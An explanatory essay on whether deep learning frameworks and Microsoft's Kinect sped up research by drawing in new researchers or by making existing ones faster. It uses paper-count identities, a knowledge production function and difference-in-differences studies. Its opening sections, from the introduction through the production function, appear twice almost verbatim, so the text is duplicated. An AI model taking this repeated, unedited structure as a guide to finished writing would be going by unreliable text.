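# More researchers or faster researchers: how deep learning tools fed progress in machine learning

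## Two ways a tool can speed up a field

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn their behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Deep learning is a form of machine learning that uses neural networks, which are long chains of simple mathematical operations arranged in layers, with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. It took over computer vision in 2012 and 2013, then spread to speech and text. Deep learning research is mostly experimental. A researcher thinks of a different network or a different way to train one, writes the code, runs it on a fast chip and compares the result with earlier ones.

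Deep learning software has changed enormously since about 2008, and the field has grown over the same period. François Chollet, who wrote Keras, one of the standard libraries, estimated in *Deep Learning with Python* (Manning, 2017) that the number of people working on deep learning had gone from a few hundred to tens of thousands in five years. A better tool could have sped up progress in that period by letting more people do research in the field (the entry channel) or by letting each researcher do more (the speed channel). Most tools probably do some of both. Telling the two channels apart takes some care, because they have the same effect on the most obvious measure of a field's output.

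### A field of 100 researchers

Suppose a field has 100 researchers who each finish two projects a year, for a total of 200. If a new tool is so much easier to learn than the old ones that another 100 people join and work at the same pace, the field finishes 400 projects a year. If the tool instead attracts no one new but halves the time a project takes, the original 100 researchers finish four each, which also makes 400.

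The differences between the two fields appear if we assume that every project becomes a paper that needs three reviews from other researchers, and that each field shares 1,000 graphics chips, the hardware on which people train neural networks.

| | Before the tool | Twice the researchers | Twice the projects each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| Projects a year | 200 | 400 | 400 |
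| Reviews a year | 600 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Reviews per researcher | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Newcomers to train | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Chips per researcher | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Chips per project | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

In the field that grew by entry, everyone still writes six reviews a year, because each new author is also a possible reviewer. In the field that got faster, everyone writes twelve, and a tool that shortens experiments doesn't make it quicker to read somebody else's paper. The figure of six assumes that newcomers are ready to judge papers. If they aren't, the original 100 researchers in the field that grew by entry also write twelve reviews each, at least for a while. *Behind the Paper Explosion* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026), a study of publishing in computer science, argues that when real conferences grow through more authors, they also gain potential reviewers, provided that they train those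 reviewers and match them to papers they understand.

Training newcomers also reduces the number of projects completed. If each newcomer takes up a tenth of a year of an experienced researcher's time, 100 newcomers take up ten researcher-years, enough for 20 projects, so the first-year total is 380. In the faster field, the only training time is what its 100 members spend learning the tool.

Neither tool adds hardware, so chips per project fall by half in both fields. If a worthwhile project really needs its five chips, the field still finishes 200 projects a year, and the extra people or hours go unused until chips are free. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which models how AI research feeds on itself, treats experimental compute (the computation spent on trying out ideas) as a separate input because a shortage of it could hold back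 progress however much labour is available. The entry channel also leaves each person with half as many chips. A researcher with ten chips can put them all on one large experiment for a while, but with five, that experiment takes twice as long or doesn't happen.

### Papers, authors and credit

Outside the imaginary field, the nearest thing to a count of projects is a count of papers, and it obeys an identity:

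papers = active authors × papers per author

An active author is a person who published at least one paper in the field in the given year. The number of papers equals the number of active authors times papers per author, and this identity lets us split growth in papers into two parts. Because the two factors multiply, each one's share of the growth is the logarithm of its own growth factor divided by the logarithm of the growth factor for papers. If papers grew eightfold while active authors grew sixfold, papers per author grew by a third, and the authors' share of the growth is log 6 divided by log 8, or 86%. If authors grew tenfold and papers per author fell by a fifth, papers again grew eightfold, but the authors' share is 111% and the other share is minus 11%. A share above 100% means that the other factor fell. Li and colleagues apply this split to computer science papers from 2010 to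 2025 and attribute nearly all of the growth to the number of authors.

Anyone doing the sum must first decide who gets credit for a joint paper, such as one by Aylin, Ben, Carla and Dev, with Aylin listed first.

- Whole counting credits each of the four with one paper.
- Fractional counting credits each of them with a quarter.
- First-author counting credits Aylin with one paper and the others with none.

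The credits for a four-author paper add up to one under fractional and first-author counting, which matches the number of papers, so the identity holds for both. For first-author counting, the formula includes only people who were first author on at least one paper that year. Under whole counting the credits add up to four, so the total has to be divided by average team size to give the number of papers. Fractional output per author therefore equals whole-count output per author divided by average team size.

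The choice of counting rule can reverse the answer to whether tools made researchers faster. If the four authors each write one paper alone in one year and then write four papers together the next, taking turns as first author, each author's output rises from one paper to four by whole counting. By the other two rules it stays the same, since there are four people and four papers in both years. Something similar happened on arXiv, where computer scientists post papers before publication. Li and colleagues report that whole-count output per author rose by 53% between 2010–2012 and 2023–2025 while fractional output fell by 15%, because teams grew faster than the number of papers per author.

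Fractional counting seems the better default for that question, though it is crude, since a person who did nine tenths of the work on Aylin's paper still gets a quarter of the credit. A worse problem is that papers per author is an average over everyone active, so it can change when new people enter. In the earlier example, 100 researchers wrote two papers each. Suppose a tool raises that to three each and also brings in 100 beginners who write one each. The field now has 400 papers from 200 authors, still two each, so in the identity, all the growth comes from the number of authors. Yet the original researchers became 50% faster and wrote half of the 200 extra papers. Detecting this requires following the same people from year to year, as Li and colleagues do for part of their data. The identity also doesn't explain why new authors arrived. The cause could be a tool, money, or a change of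 fashion.

### Papers, records and efficiency

Counting papers is one way to measure what a field produces, and researchers use at least two others. One is the benchmark record. A benchmark is a shared test with fixed scoring, such as a large set of labelled photographs, and its record is the best score anyone has reached on it. A single paper can raise the record a lot, while many others don't raise it at all. Records are flawed measures too, because they stop being informative once scores approach the maximum and because a team can often set one by running a known method on more hardware.

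Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Holding performance fixed removes most of the effect of bigger budgets. Cunningham and colleagues accordingly define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training computation that a given capability requires. In their example, the training time needed to match the text-prediction accuracy of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or roughly a factor of 2.5 a year. They distinguish algorithmic efficiency from capability because capability also rises when somebody buys more computation.

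The three measures can change independently. A laboratory may set a record by training an old method with ten times the computation, which involves no algorithmic progress. A student who matches last year's score with half the computation has made algorithmic progress but set no record. A paper count gives each of their papers the same weight as one that achieves neither.

Papers can arguably even be counted as research effort rather than progress. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) measures research productivity, the rate of progress divided by research effort, in several industries. For medicine, it uses years of life saved as the output and publications as the effort. Publications on cancer grew 3.5-fold between 1975 and 2006, and years of life saved per publication fell by a factor of 1.2. Counting only publications of clinical trials, effort grew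 14-fold and productivity fell by a factor of 4.8. By this measure, a tool that doubles the number of papers has doubled the effort, and its effect on progress is still an open question.

### From effort to ideas

Economists connect effort to progress with a knowledge production function, a formula relating new ideas to the research effort spent and to the ideas already found. Cunningham and colleagues use a version that goes back to a 1995 growth model by Charles Jones, who is also one of Bloom's co-authors:

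Ȧ = L^λ · A^(1−β)

A is the stock of ideas. For AI, this means algorithmic efficiency, so A doubles when the same performance takes half the computation. Ȧ is how much A increases per year. L is research labour, in the simplest case the number of researchers. The two Greek letters are exponents that describe how well labour and past ideas produce new ones.

λ (lambda) describes what happens when more people work at the same time. If it equals 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as many new ideas. If it is 3/4, a value that Bloom and colleagues try as a check on their results, doubling the researchers multiplies new ideas by only 1.68. The shortfall is the duplication effect, which economists also call "stepping on toes": two groups chase the same idea and the field learns it once. Bloom and colleagues give a further reason for diminishing returns, that the best people may already be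 in the field, so that later recruits are less talented. They also suggest that duplication should bite harder when research doubles within a single year than when it grows slowly, which is a point to keep in mind about tools that bring in a crowd quickly. Economists have not agreed on the value of λ. Some have proposed that it could exceed 1, if researchers learn enough from one another.

β (beta) describes whether ideas get harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which turns the left side into a growth rate:

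Ȧ/A = L^λ · A^(−β)

If β is zero, A drops out of the right side, and a constant number of researchers can keep efficiency growing by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate unless the field adds enough researchers to compensate. If λ is also 1, the field has to double its staff each time A doubles to keep the growth rate constant. If β is negative, past discoveries help so much that growth accelerates even with no new staff.

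Evidence from other industries mostly points to a β above zero. The best-known case is Moore's Law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Bloom and colleagues find that chip density grew at a steady rate of about 35% a year from 1971 to 2014, while the research effort behind it rose 18-fold. Their β for chips is still only 0.2, because density multiplied so much that each doubling took relatively little extra effort. They get 3.4 for the American economy as a whole, and either 4.5 or 7.2 for corn yields, depending on which research spending they include. Their only negative estimate is for one of their two cotton series. Economists often combine the two exponents into one figure, the returns to research, which compares the growth of A with the growth of effort.

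The entry channel raises L in the formula directly. The speed channel can be included by convention. If 100 researchers work twice as fast, we can count them as 200 effective researchers, and λ and β then apply to both channels alike. This may be too simple. The decline in talent that Bloom and colleagues describe applies to new recruits, not to veterans with better software. One researcher running four projects can also avoid duplicating work, whereas four strangers may not know about each other's projects. On the other hand, one person's four projects may all be versions of the same hunch, and outsiders sometimes bring methods that nobody in the field knew. I don't expect these differences to cancel exactly, and the formula doesn't show how to weigh them.

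## Two ways a tool can speed up a field

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn their behaviour from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Deep learning is the form of machine learning that took over computer vision in 2012 and 2013 and then spread to speech and text. It uses neural networks, which are long chains of simple mathematical operations, arranged in layers, with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Research on deep learning is mostly experimental. A researcher has an idea for a different network or a different way to train one, writes the code, runs it on a fast chip and compares the result with earlier ones.

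Deep learning software has changed enormously since about 2008, and the field has grown over the same years. François Chollet, who wrote Keras, a standard library, estimated in *Deep Learning with Python* (Manning, 2017) that the number of people working on deep learning had gone from a few hundred to tens of thousands in five years. A better tool could have helped progress in that period by letting more people do research in the field (the entry channel) or by letting each researcher do more (the speed channel). Most tools probably do some of both. Telling the channels apart takes some care, because the most obvious measure of a field's output is the same either way.

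### A field of 100 researchers

Suppose a field has 100 researchers who each finish two projects a year, for a total of 200. If a new tool is so much easier to learn than the old ones that another 100 people join and work at the same pace, the field finishes 400 projects a year. If the tool instead attracts no one new but halves the time a project takes, the original 100 researchers finish four each, which also makes 400.

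The two fields differ once we also assume that every project becomes a paper that needs three reviews from other researchers, and that researchers in each field share 1,000 graphics chips, the hardware people use to train neural networks.

| | Before the tool | Twice the researchers | Twice the projects each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| Projects a year | 200 | 400 | 400 |
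| Reviews a year | 600 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Reviews per researcher | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Newcomers to train | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Chips per researcher | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Chips per project | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

In the field that grew by entry, everyone still writes six reviews a year, because each new author is also a possible reviewer. Everyone writes twelve in the field that got faster, because a tool that shortens experiments doesn't shorten the time it takes to read someone else's paper. The figure of six is optimistic, because it assumes the newcomers are ready to judge papers. If they aren't, the original 100 researchers write twelve reviews each in that field too, at least for a while. *Behind the Paper Explosion* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026), a study of publishing in computer science, argues that when real conferences grow by adding authors, they also gain potential reviewers, provided that they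 train them and match them to papers they understand.

Training newcomers also reduces the number of projects a field completes. If each newcomer takes up a tenth of a year of an experienced researcher's time, 100 newcomers take up ten researcher-years, or 20 projects, and the first-year total is 380. In the faster field, the only training time is what its 100 members spend learning the tool.

Neither tool adds chips, so chips per project fall by half in both fields. If a worthwhile project needs five chips, the field still finishes 200 projects a year, because the extra people or hours can't be used until chips are free. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, treat experimental compute (the computation used to try out ideas) as a separate input to AI research, and warn that a shortage of it could become a bottleneck. The entry channel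 also leaves each researcher with half as many chips. A large experiment that one researcher could run on ten chips takes twice as long on five, or doesn't happen.

### Papers, authors and credit

Outside the imaginary field, the nearest thing to a count of projects is a count of papers, and it obeys an identity:

papers = active authors × papers per author

An active author is a person who published at least one paper in the field in the given year. The equation is true by arithmetic, and it is useful for splitting growth in papers into two parts. Because the two factors multiply, each one's share of the growth is the logarithm of its own growth divided by the logarithm of the growth in papers. If papers grew eightfold while active authors grew sixfold, papers per author must have grown by a third, and the authors' share of the growth is log 6 divided by log 8, or 86%. If authors grew tenfold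 and papers per author fell by a fifth, papers again grew eightfold, but the authors' share is 111% and the other share is minus 11%. A share above 100% means that the other factor fell. Li and colleagues apply this split to computer science papers from 2010 to 2025 and attribute nearly all of the growth to the increase in authors.

Doing the sum requires first deciding who gets credit for a joint paper. For example, Aylin, Ben, Carla and Dev might write a paper together, with Aylin listed first.

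- Whole counting credits each of the four with one paper.
- Fractional counting credits each of them with a quarter.
- First-author counting credits Aylin with one paper and the others with none.

Under fractional and first-author counting, the credits add up to one, which is the actual number of papers, so the identity holds for both. (For first-author counting, the formula includes only people who were first author on at least one paper that year.) Under whole counting, the credits add up to four, and dividing by the average team size gives the actual number of papers. In the same way, fractional output per author equals whole-count output per author divided by average team size.

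The choice of counting rule can reverse the answer to whether tools made researchers faster. If four researchers each write one paper alone in one year, then write four papers together the next year and take turns as first author, whole counting shows each person's output rising from one paper to four. Fractional and first-author counting show no change, since four people produced four papers in both years. Something like this happened on arXiv, the server where computer scientists post papers before publication. Between 2010–2012 and 2023–2025, whole-count output per author rose by 53% while fractional output fell by 15%, because teams grew faster than the number of papers per author.

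Fractional counting seems the better default for that question, though it is crude, since someone who did nine tenths of the work on Aylin's paper still gets a quarter of the credit. A worse problem is that papers per author is an average over everyone active, and new entrants change that average. In the earlier example, 100 researchers wrote two papers each. If a tool raises their output to three each and also brings in 100 beginners who write one each, the field has 400 papers from 200 authors. That is still two each, so the identity assigns all the growth to the number of authors, even though the original researchers became 50% faster and wrote half of the 200 extra papers. Detecting this requires following the same people from year to year, as Li and colleagues do for part of their data. The identity also does not explain why new authors arrived, which could be because of a tool, money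 or a change of fashion.

### Papers, records and efficiency

Papers are one measure of a field's output, and researchers use at least two others. One is the record on a benchmark, which is a shared test with fixed scoring, such as a large set of labelled photographs. The record is the best score anyone has reached so far. A single paper can improve it a lot, even if a thousand others fall short of it. But records stop being informative once scores approach the maximum, and a team can often set one by running a known method on more hardware.

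Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Cunningham and colleagues accordingly define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training computation that a given capability requires. Their example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The training time needed to match GPT-2's accuracy at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or roughly two and a half times a year. They distinguish efficiency from capability, which also rises when somebody buys more computation.

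Records, algorithmic progress and paper counts can change independently. A laboratory may set a record by training an old method with ten times the computation, without any algorithmic progress. A student who matches last year's score with half the computation has made algorithmic progress but set no record. If each writes one paper, a paper count gives both the same weight as a paper that achieves neither.

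Papers could arguably be counted as research effort rather than as progress. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) studies research productivity, the rate of progress divided by research effort, in several industries. For medicine, it uses years of life saved as the output and publications as the effort. Publications on cancer grew 3.5-fold between 1975 and 2006, and years of life saved per publication fell slightly, by a factor of 1.2. When only publications of clinical trials are counted, effort grew 14-fold and productivity fell by a factor of 4.8. By this measure, a tool that doubles the number of papers has doubled research effort, but the doubling doesn't show whether progress increased.

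### From effort to ideas

Economists connect effort to progress with a knowledge production function, a formula relating new ideas to the research effort spent and to the ideas already found. Cunningham and colleagues start from a version that goes back to a 1995 growth model by the economist Charles Jones:

Ȧ = L^λ · A^(1−β)

A is the stock of ideas. For AI, it stands for algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when the same performance takes half the computation. Ȧ is how much A increases per year. L is research labour, in the simplest case the number of researchers. The two Greek letters describe how well labour and past ideas produce new ideas.

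λ (lambda) covers what happens when more people work at the same time. If it equals 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as many new ideas. If it is 3/4, a value that Bloom and colleagues try as a check on their results, doubling the researchers multiplies new ideas by only 1.68. The shortfall is the duplication effect, which economists also call "stepping on toes": two groups chase the same idea and the field learns it once. Bringing in less talented people as research expands would lower the yield too. Both effects should bite harder when research doubles within a single year than when it grows slowly, which matters for tools that bring in a crowd quickly. Economists have not agreed on the value of λ, and at least one has considered that it might exceed 1, if researchers gain enough from having others around.

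β (beta) covers whether ideas get harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which turns the left side into a growth rate:

Ȧ/A = L^λ · A^(−β)

If β is zero, A drops out of the right side, and a constant number of researchers can keep efficiency growing by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate unless more researchers make up the difference. If λ is also 1, the field has to double its number of researchers each time A doubles to keep growth steady. If β is negative, past discoveries help so much that growth accelerates even without more researchers.

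Estimates of β for other industries are mostly above zero. The best-known case is Moore's Law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Bloom and colleagues treat chip density as having grown at a steady 35% a year from 1971 to 2014, and find that the research effort behind it rose 18-fold. Their β for chips is only 0.2, because density doubled so many times that each doubling needed relatively little extra effort. They estimate a β of 3.4 for the American economy as a whole, and 4.5 or 7.2 for corn yields, depending on the version of the estimate. Their only negative estimate is for one of two cotton series. Economists often combine λ and β into one figure, the returns to research, which compares the growth of A with the growth of effort.

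Newcomers raise L in the formula, but the speed channel has to be included by convention. If 100 researchers work twice as fast, one can count them as 200 effective researchers, so that λ and β apply to both channels alike. This is convenient but may be too simple, because the channels differ. Average talent may fall as a field recruits more people, but not when its existing researchers get better software. One researcher running four projects can also avoid duplicating work more easily than four strangers can. But those four projects may all be versions of the same hunch, and outsiders sometimes bring methods that nobody in the field knew. These differences probably don't cancel exactly, and the formula doesn't show how to weigh them.

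### What the frameworks made unnecessary

A framework is a software library that supplies the standard parts for building and training neural networks. Each task it automates can speed up the field in both ways, by saving time for researchers who already had the skill and by letting people who lacked it start doing research.

The oldest chore was computing gradients. To train a network, a program needs the gradient, which describes how the error changes when each weight moves a little. Until the 2000s, people who worked on neural networks coded their own gradient calculations, usually in C++, according to *Introduction to ML frameworks*, a chapter in a later edition of Chollet's *Deep Learning with Python*. The survey *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) calls differentiation by hand "time consuming and prone to error", and the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes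 that the problem grows with the complexity of the model. The work was therefore hardest for anyone trying a new and complicated design. A method for automating it had been published in 1964, but machine learning researchers hardly used it.

Using graphics chips then required another skill. NVIDIA, which makes the chips, released a programming interface called CUDA in 2006 or 2007 (the two editions of Chollet's book differ), and researchers began writing neural networks in it around 2009. These were mostly one-off programs for a single chip, and they still didn't compute gradients automatically. A researcher who wanted the speed needed to know calculus, C++ and CUDA, or have a colleague who did.

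Theano, which a group at the University of Montreal had been developing since 2008, removed the need for most of this. *Theano* (Al-Rfou, Alain and colleagues, 2016) describes the process. The user writes a formula in Python, a comparatively easy language. Theano stores the formula as a graph of operations, works backwards through the graph to get the gradient, and then generates and compiles the C++ or CUDA code. Moving from an ordinary processor to a graphics chip takes one configuration flag. Users still had to build the network themselves. In PyImageSearch's *An interview with Francois Chollet* (2018), Chollet remembered liking Theano a lot but finding it "very low-level, pretty difficult to use". Torch 7, a rival from the same years, also ran on graphics chips, but its users worked in a language called Lua and, as he recalled, had to write their own code to load each data format.

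Caffe, developed at Berkeley, addressed a different problem. Jia, Shelhamer and colleagues (2014) wrote in *Caffe* that reproducing a published result could take a researcher months. The software let people build a network from ready-made layers in a configuration file, and it came with trained copies of well-known image networks and the recipes for training them. A newcomer to computer vision could start by adapting one of these models to a new task, which saved the time and hardware needed to train one from scratch.

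Keras, which Chollet launched in March 2015 on top of Theano, did something similar for people whose networks were not suited to Caffe. Chollet was working on language, and existing tools had almost no support for recurrent networks, which read a sequence step by step. Keras supplied ready-made layers and a training procedure, so users no longer had to write their own. In November 2015 Google released TensorFlow, which adopted many of Theano's ideas. It also added support for spreading a computation over many machines, which until then had been a job for specialists. Keras soon ran on TensorFlow as well.

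Facebook released PyTorch about a year later, and it mainly saved researchers time. Theano and TensorFlow required users to describe the whole computation as a graph before running any of it, which made some ordinary programming awkward. Theano, for instance, needed a special operation for loops of unknown length, and *Automatic differentiation in ML* (2018) lists recursion among the things that graph-based frameworks could not express. Compiled graphs are also hard to debug, since the code that runs is not the code the researcher wrote. PyTorch instead records operations as an ordinary Python program runs, though this made it slower on models with many very small calculations. Theano's development ended in 2017, according to the survey *Unveiling the frontiers of deep learning* (2023).

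By then Chollet could write, in the Manning edition, that deep learning had once required C++ and CUDA expertise that few people had, and that basic Python was now enough for advanced research. He named the new tools as a key factor in the inflow of people. He had built one of those tools, so he had an interest in the claim, and one page earlier he gives another cause: a wave of investment, with venture capital for AI rising from about $19 million in 2011 to $394 million in 2014. The timing also weakens the case for the tools as the main cause. Theano had existed for several years before it caught on in 2013 and 2014, and the later edition of Deep Learning with Python places that rise after a neural network's success in the 2012 ImageNet image-recognition contest had set off wide interest in the field. On that account, the frameworks still helped people enter the field, but those people already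 wanted to come, so the tools were one cause among several.

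## Cheap motion sensing after the Kinect hack of 2010

Deep learning frameworks spread while interest in neural networks was already rising, so their users might have entered the field anyway. A cleaner test would use a tool that arrived for reasons unrelated to the state of the research field it entered. Microsoft's Kinect, an add-on for the Xbox 360 games console, comes close. It went on sale on 4 November 2010, and a week later a student had made it usable as a laboratory instrument. Neither Microsoft nor the researchers who benefited had planned this.

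### A laboratory instrument for $150

Motion sensing is the part of computer vision that tracks the position and movement of people and objects in three dimensions. Furman and Teodoridis (2020), in *Automation, Research Technology, and Researchers’ Trajectories*, describe two generations of methods before Kinect. Researchers first used ordinary cameras and wrote software that inferred depth from the known sizes of objects, and movement from successive images, but it was slow and made many errors. Later they could buy time-of-flight cameras, which measure depth directly, for $10,000 to $20,000. These had low resolution and handled changes in lighting poorly, so researchers still had to write code to clean the data, fill the gaps and trace the movement. Most of that code suited only the setting its author worked in. Researchers in other fields who wanted a computer to follow a moving hand had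 to become motion-sensing specialists or work with one.

Kinect cost $150 and combined a colour camera, a depth sensor and microphones with pattern-recognition software that tracked several people at once in real time. It performed poorly in bright sunlight, but indoors a novice could use its output without writing specialist code.

At first only an Xbox could read that output. On launch day Adafruit, which sells electronics kits, offered $1,000 for the first open-source driver, software that would let other machines read the device. Microsoft replied that it would work with law enforcement to keep Kinect tamper-resistant, and Adafruit doubled the prize. Héctor Martín, a Spanish computer science undergraduate who didn't own an Xbox, won it on 11 November with a Kinect he had bought that morning. Within ten days Microsoft announced that it would not take legal action against people who adapted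 the device.

### Why a surprise helps

Comparing a field before and after a new tool usually mixes the effect of the tool with the effect of the excitement that led somebody to build it. Microsoft set Kinect's launch date to compete with Nintendo and Sony for video game players, so researchers could not have postponed projects to wait for it or moved into motion sensing to be ready. If their output changed abruptly after November 2010, and the output of similar researchers elsewhere did not, the tool is the most likely cause.

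The surprise also helps to separate the two channels. Researchers who had already published on motion sensing can't have entered the field because of Kinect, so any extra output from them came through the speed channel. Those who first published on it afterwards may have come through the entry channel. But the surprise doesn't separate the effect of the tool from the effects of other things that arrived in the same week, such as the low price and heavy publicity.

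### The sample and the comparison group

Furman and Teodoridis compared publications from 2007 to 2010 with those from 2011 to 2014, using IEEE Xplore, a database of journals and conference proceedings in computer science and electrical engineering. About 1.39 million people published in the database in those eight years, and 430,779 of them published both before and after the Kinect launch. The main analysis covers the people in this group who had three to 50 publications in the first period. Of these, 12,549 had published on motion sensing before Kinect, 9,590 did so only afterwards, and 160,845 never did.

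Comparing these groups directly would be misleading, since the people who worked on motion sensing already published more than average. Furman and Teodoridis therefore grouped researchers with similar records in 2007–2010 into bins and compared them within each bin. They matched on citation-weighted output and number of co-authors in each year, and on the spread of topics. For the outsiders, they also matched on distance from motion sensing in the co-author network. Someone who had written with a motion-sensing researcher on another subject counted as close, that person's co-authors counted as further away, and so on.

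They then used difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in one group with the change in another. Researchers already in motion sensing went from an average of 1.18 papers a year to 1.25, while their matches fell from 1.21 to 1.15. Outsiders who took up motion sensing went from 1.07 to 1.68, while their matches fell from 1.09 to 1.02. Dividing each group's growth ratio by that of its matches gives a gain of about 11% for the first group and 67% for the second. The full estimates, which also allow for career age and fixed differences between individuals, are slightly lower, at 9% and 65%.

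Furman and Teodoridis also used a topic model, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together, to see whether researchers changed subject. They ran it on the abstracts of each year's papers and got about 50 topics. A researcher's breadth is the number of topics their work covers in a year. Furman and Teodoridis measured movement by adding up the distances from each of a researcher's topics last year to each of their topics this year, then dividing by the number of topics last year. A researcher who had one topic last year and now has two, at distances of 0.2 and 0.9 from it, scores 1.1.

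| Change relative to matched researchers | Already in motion sensing | Outsiders, all papers | Outsiders, without their motion-sensing papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers a year | +9% | +65% | +36% |
| Papers weighted by citations | +9% | +71% | +39% |
| Different topics a year | +5% | +43% | +21% |
| Distance from last year's topics | +7% | +66% | +22% |
| New co-authors a year | +5% | +59% | +30% |

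The specialists' output rose slightly after Kinect, which does not support the fear that automation would make them redundant. The researchers who had concentrated most on motion sensing before Kinect broadened their work the most. One of them adapted his field's detection methods to diagnose malaria and identify tumours. A researcher from outside the field, who had worked on sound waves, began using audio and video together to detect seizures in infants.

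The measures of breadth and movement depend partly on output. Someone who writes more papers covers more topics, and each extra topic adds to the distance score even if it is close to the old ones. The number of topics outsiders covered grew by less than the number of papers they wrote. An older measure, based on IEEE's fixed list of subject categories, also rose, by 32% for outsiders and 7% for insiders. So people probably did spread out, but much of the measured spread comes from writing more papers.

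### How much of the 65% to believe

The 9% is the more trustworthy of the two headline figures because Furman and Teodoridis could identify the insiders by their work before Kinect existed, but identified the outsiders by their work afterwards. For example, two researchers might have identical records in 2010, with no work on motion sensing. If one then gets a big grant and three students while the other becomes head of department and hardly publishes, the first is much more likely to write a motion-sensing paper in the next four years, because she writes more papers about everything. She would land in the outsider group and her colleague in the comparison group, and the difference in their output would look like an effect of Kinect.

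Matching on records before 2010 can't remove this problem. A group chosen for what it published from 2011 onwards would show a break in 2011 even if Kinect had no effect. It therefore doesn't help much that the gap between the groups was close to zero before the launch and opened immediately after.

The interpretation of the 36% in the last column of the table depends on the same point. Furman and Teodoridis read it as a spillover, meaning that access to the tool made outsiders more productive on all their subjects. That could happen if motion sensing gave them new collaborators and new ideas for their old work. But the grant and the three students would also produce a general rise in papers on unrelated topics. The true effect on outsiders is probably positive and well below 65%.

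Furman and Teodoridis credit each author with a whole paper, and the outsiders gained new co-authors almost as fast as they gained papers. Some of the outsiders' increase in papers may come from larger teams sharing credit for the same work, as happened in computer science generally. A count that divided each paper among its authors would settle this, but the study does not give one.

Outsiders seem to have contributed more than insiders, even if their estimated gain is heavily discounted. Applied to everyone in the sample, the estimates imply very roughly 1,300 extra paper credits a year from the 12,549 insiders and 6,000 from the 9,590 outsiders. If two thirds of the outsiders' gain were not real, 2,000 would remain. The outsiders were new to motion sensing but already experienced in computer science and electrical engineering, so their extra papers count as entry into motion sensing but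 as higher productivity in those disciplines as a whole.

These estimates exclude people who had never published in the database, because they have no record from before 2010 to match on. Furman and Teodoridis only count them. The number of first-time authors with a motion-sensing paper in their first year rose from 1,502 in 2010 to 2,985 in 2014, while the number of first-time authors in all other areas fell from about 152,000 to 119,000. Motion sensing attracted about 1% of newcomers in each year from 2007 to 2010, and 2.5% by 2014. If its share had stayed at 1%, about 5,000 people would have arrived through motion sensing in the four years after the launch, instead of 10,000. The extra 5,000 are the study's clearest sign that Kinect drew in new researchers, though without a comparison group nobody can say how many of them came because of it. Some would presumably have started on another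 subject otherwise, so they were new to motion sensing but did not add to the number of people entering the wider discipline.

### Who joined the teams

A cheap tool can also change which collaborators a researcher needs. Teodoridis (2018), in *Understanding Team Knowledge Production*, used the same hack to study the mix of expertise in research teams. She found that teams that would earlier have wanted a motion-sensing specialist could use the cheaper technology instead. Specialists from other areas took part more, by working with generalists, researchers whose knowledge covers several fields. For example, a generalist can see what the device could do for physiotherapy, and work with a physiotherapy specialist who knows which movements matter.

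*Jack of all trades and master of knowledge* (Nagle and Teodoridis, 2020) compared researchers of matched ability whose earlier work was more or less varied. Those who had worked on more diverse topics were three times as likely to use Kinect in their later research, according to *Don't underestimate the role of generalists in innovation* (Teodoridis, 2021). Entry into a field through a new tool may therefore start with a fairly small group who are used to moving between subjects and who then bring others in. This also fits the jump in new co-authors among the outsiders. The specialists' 9% gain is compatible with their losing places on some teams, since a researcher whom others no longer need for routine processing can spend the time on her own projects.

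### Engineered mice

With the Kinect, the price, the skill required and the quality of the instrument all changed at once, but in a case from genetics only the terms of access changed. The chemical company DuPont owned or licensed the patents on two techniques for engineering mice genetically, Cre-lox and Onco, and restricted what academics could do with the animals. In the late 1990s it signed two agreements with the National Institutes of Health, the American agency for medical research, which gave academics a free licence, dropped DuPont's claims on later discoveries and made the mice available from a non-profit supplier. *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2009) tracked citations to more than 2,000 articles that each described a new mouse. About a tenth of these mice fell under the agreements, and mice made by other techniques served as the comparison. Citations to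 the affected articles rose, by 22% to 43% according to Furman and Teodoridis's summary of the later published version, and most of the increase came from researchers or institutions that had not cited that mouse before. The citing articles also appeared in a wider range of journals and used keywords nobody had attached to those mice. The published version adds that the openness did not reduce the creation of new mice, which answers the worry that inventors would stop inventing once they had to share. "New" here means new to a particular mouse, so many of the entrants may have been experienced mouse geneticists who already had the skill but had lacked permission.

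### What carries over to the frameworks

The comparison with deep learning is weakest on cost. Kinect cut the price of a depth camera by about 99%. Theano, Caffe and Keras were free, but so were the tools they replaced, and the graphics chips, the expensive part of a deep learning experiment, stayed as expensive as before. Furman and Teodoridis argue that price was the smaller part of Kinect's effect, since a camera is a small part of a motion-sensing laboratory's budget. They concede that price may have mattered more to outsiders, who might not have spent $10,000 on a side project. They also checked which institutions gained the most highly cited motion-sensing papers and found both rich and poor ones, whereas a pure price effect should have favoured the poor. This is weak evidence, because a rich department can also decline to buy a $10,000 camera for an idea that will probably fail. If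 price did drive much of the outsiders' gain, the Kinect figures overstate what free software could do for a field whose researchers still had to obtain the hardware.

The two cases are more alike in how they reduced the skill users needed. Kinect automated work that had required specialists, and the frameworks did the same for computing gradients and programming chips. But Kinect's output, the positions of people in a room, was something an archaeologist or a roboticist could use at once, while Theano's users still had to design a network, train it and work out why it failed. The trained image networks that came with Caffe are closer to Kinect in this respect, so one might expect a larger share of their users to have come from outside machine learning.

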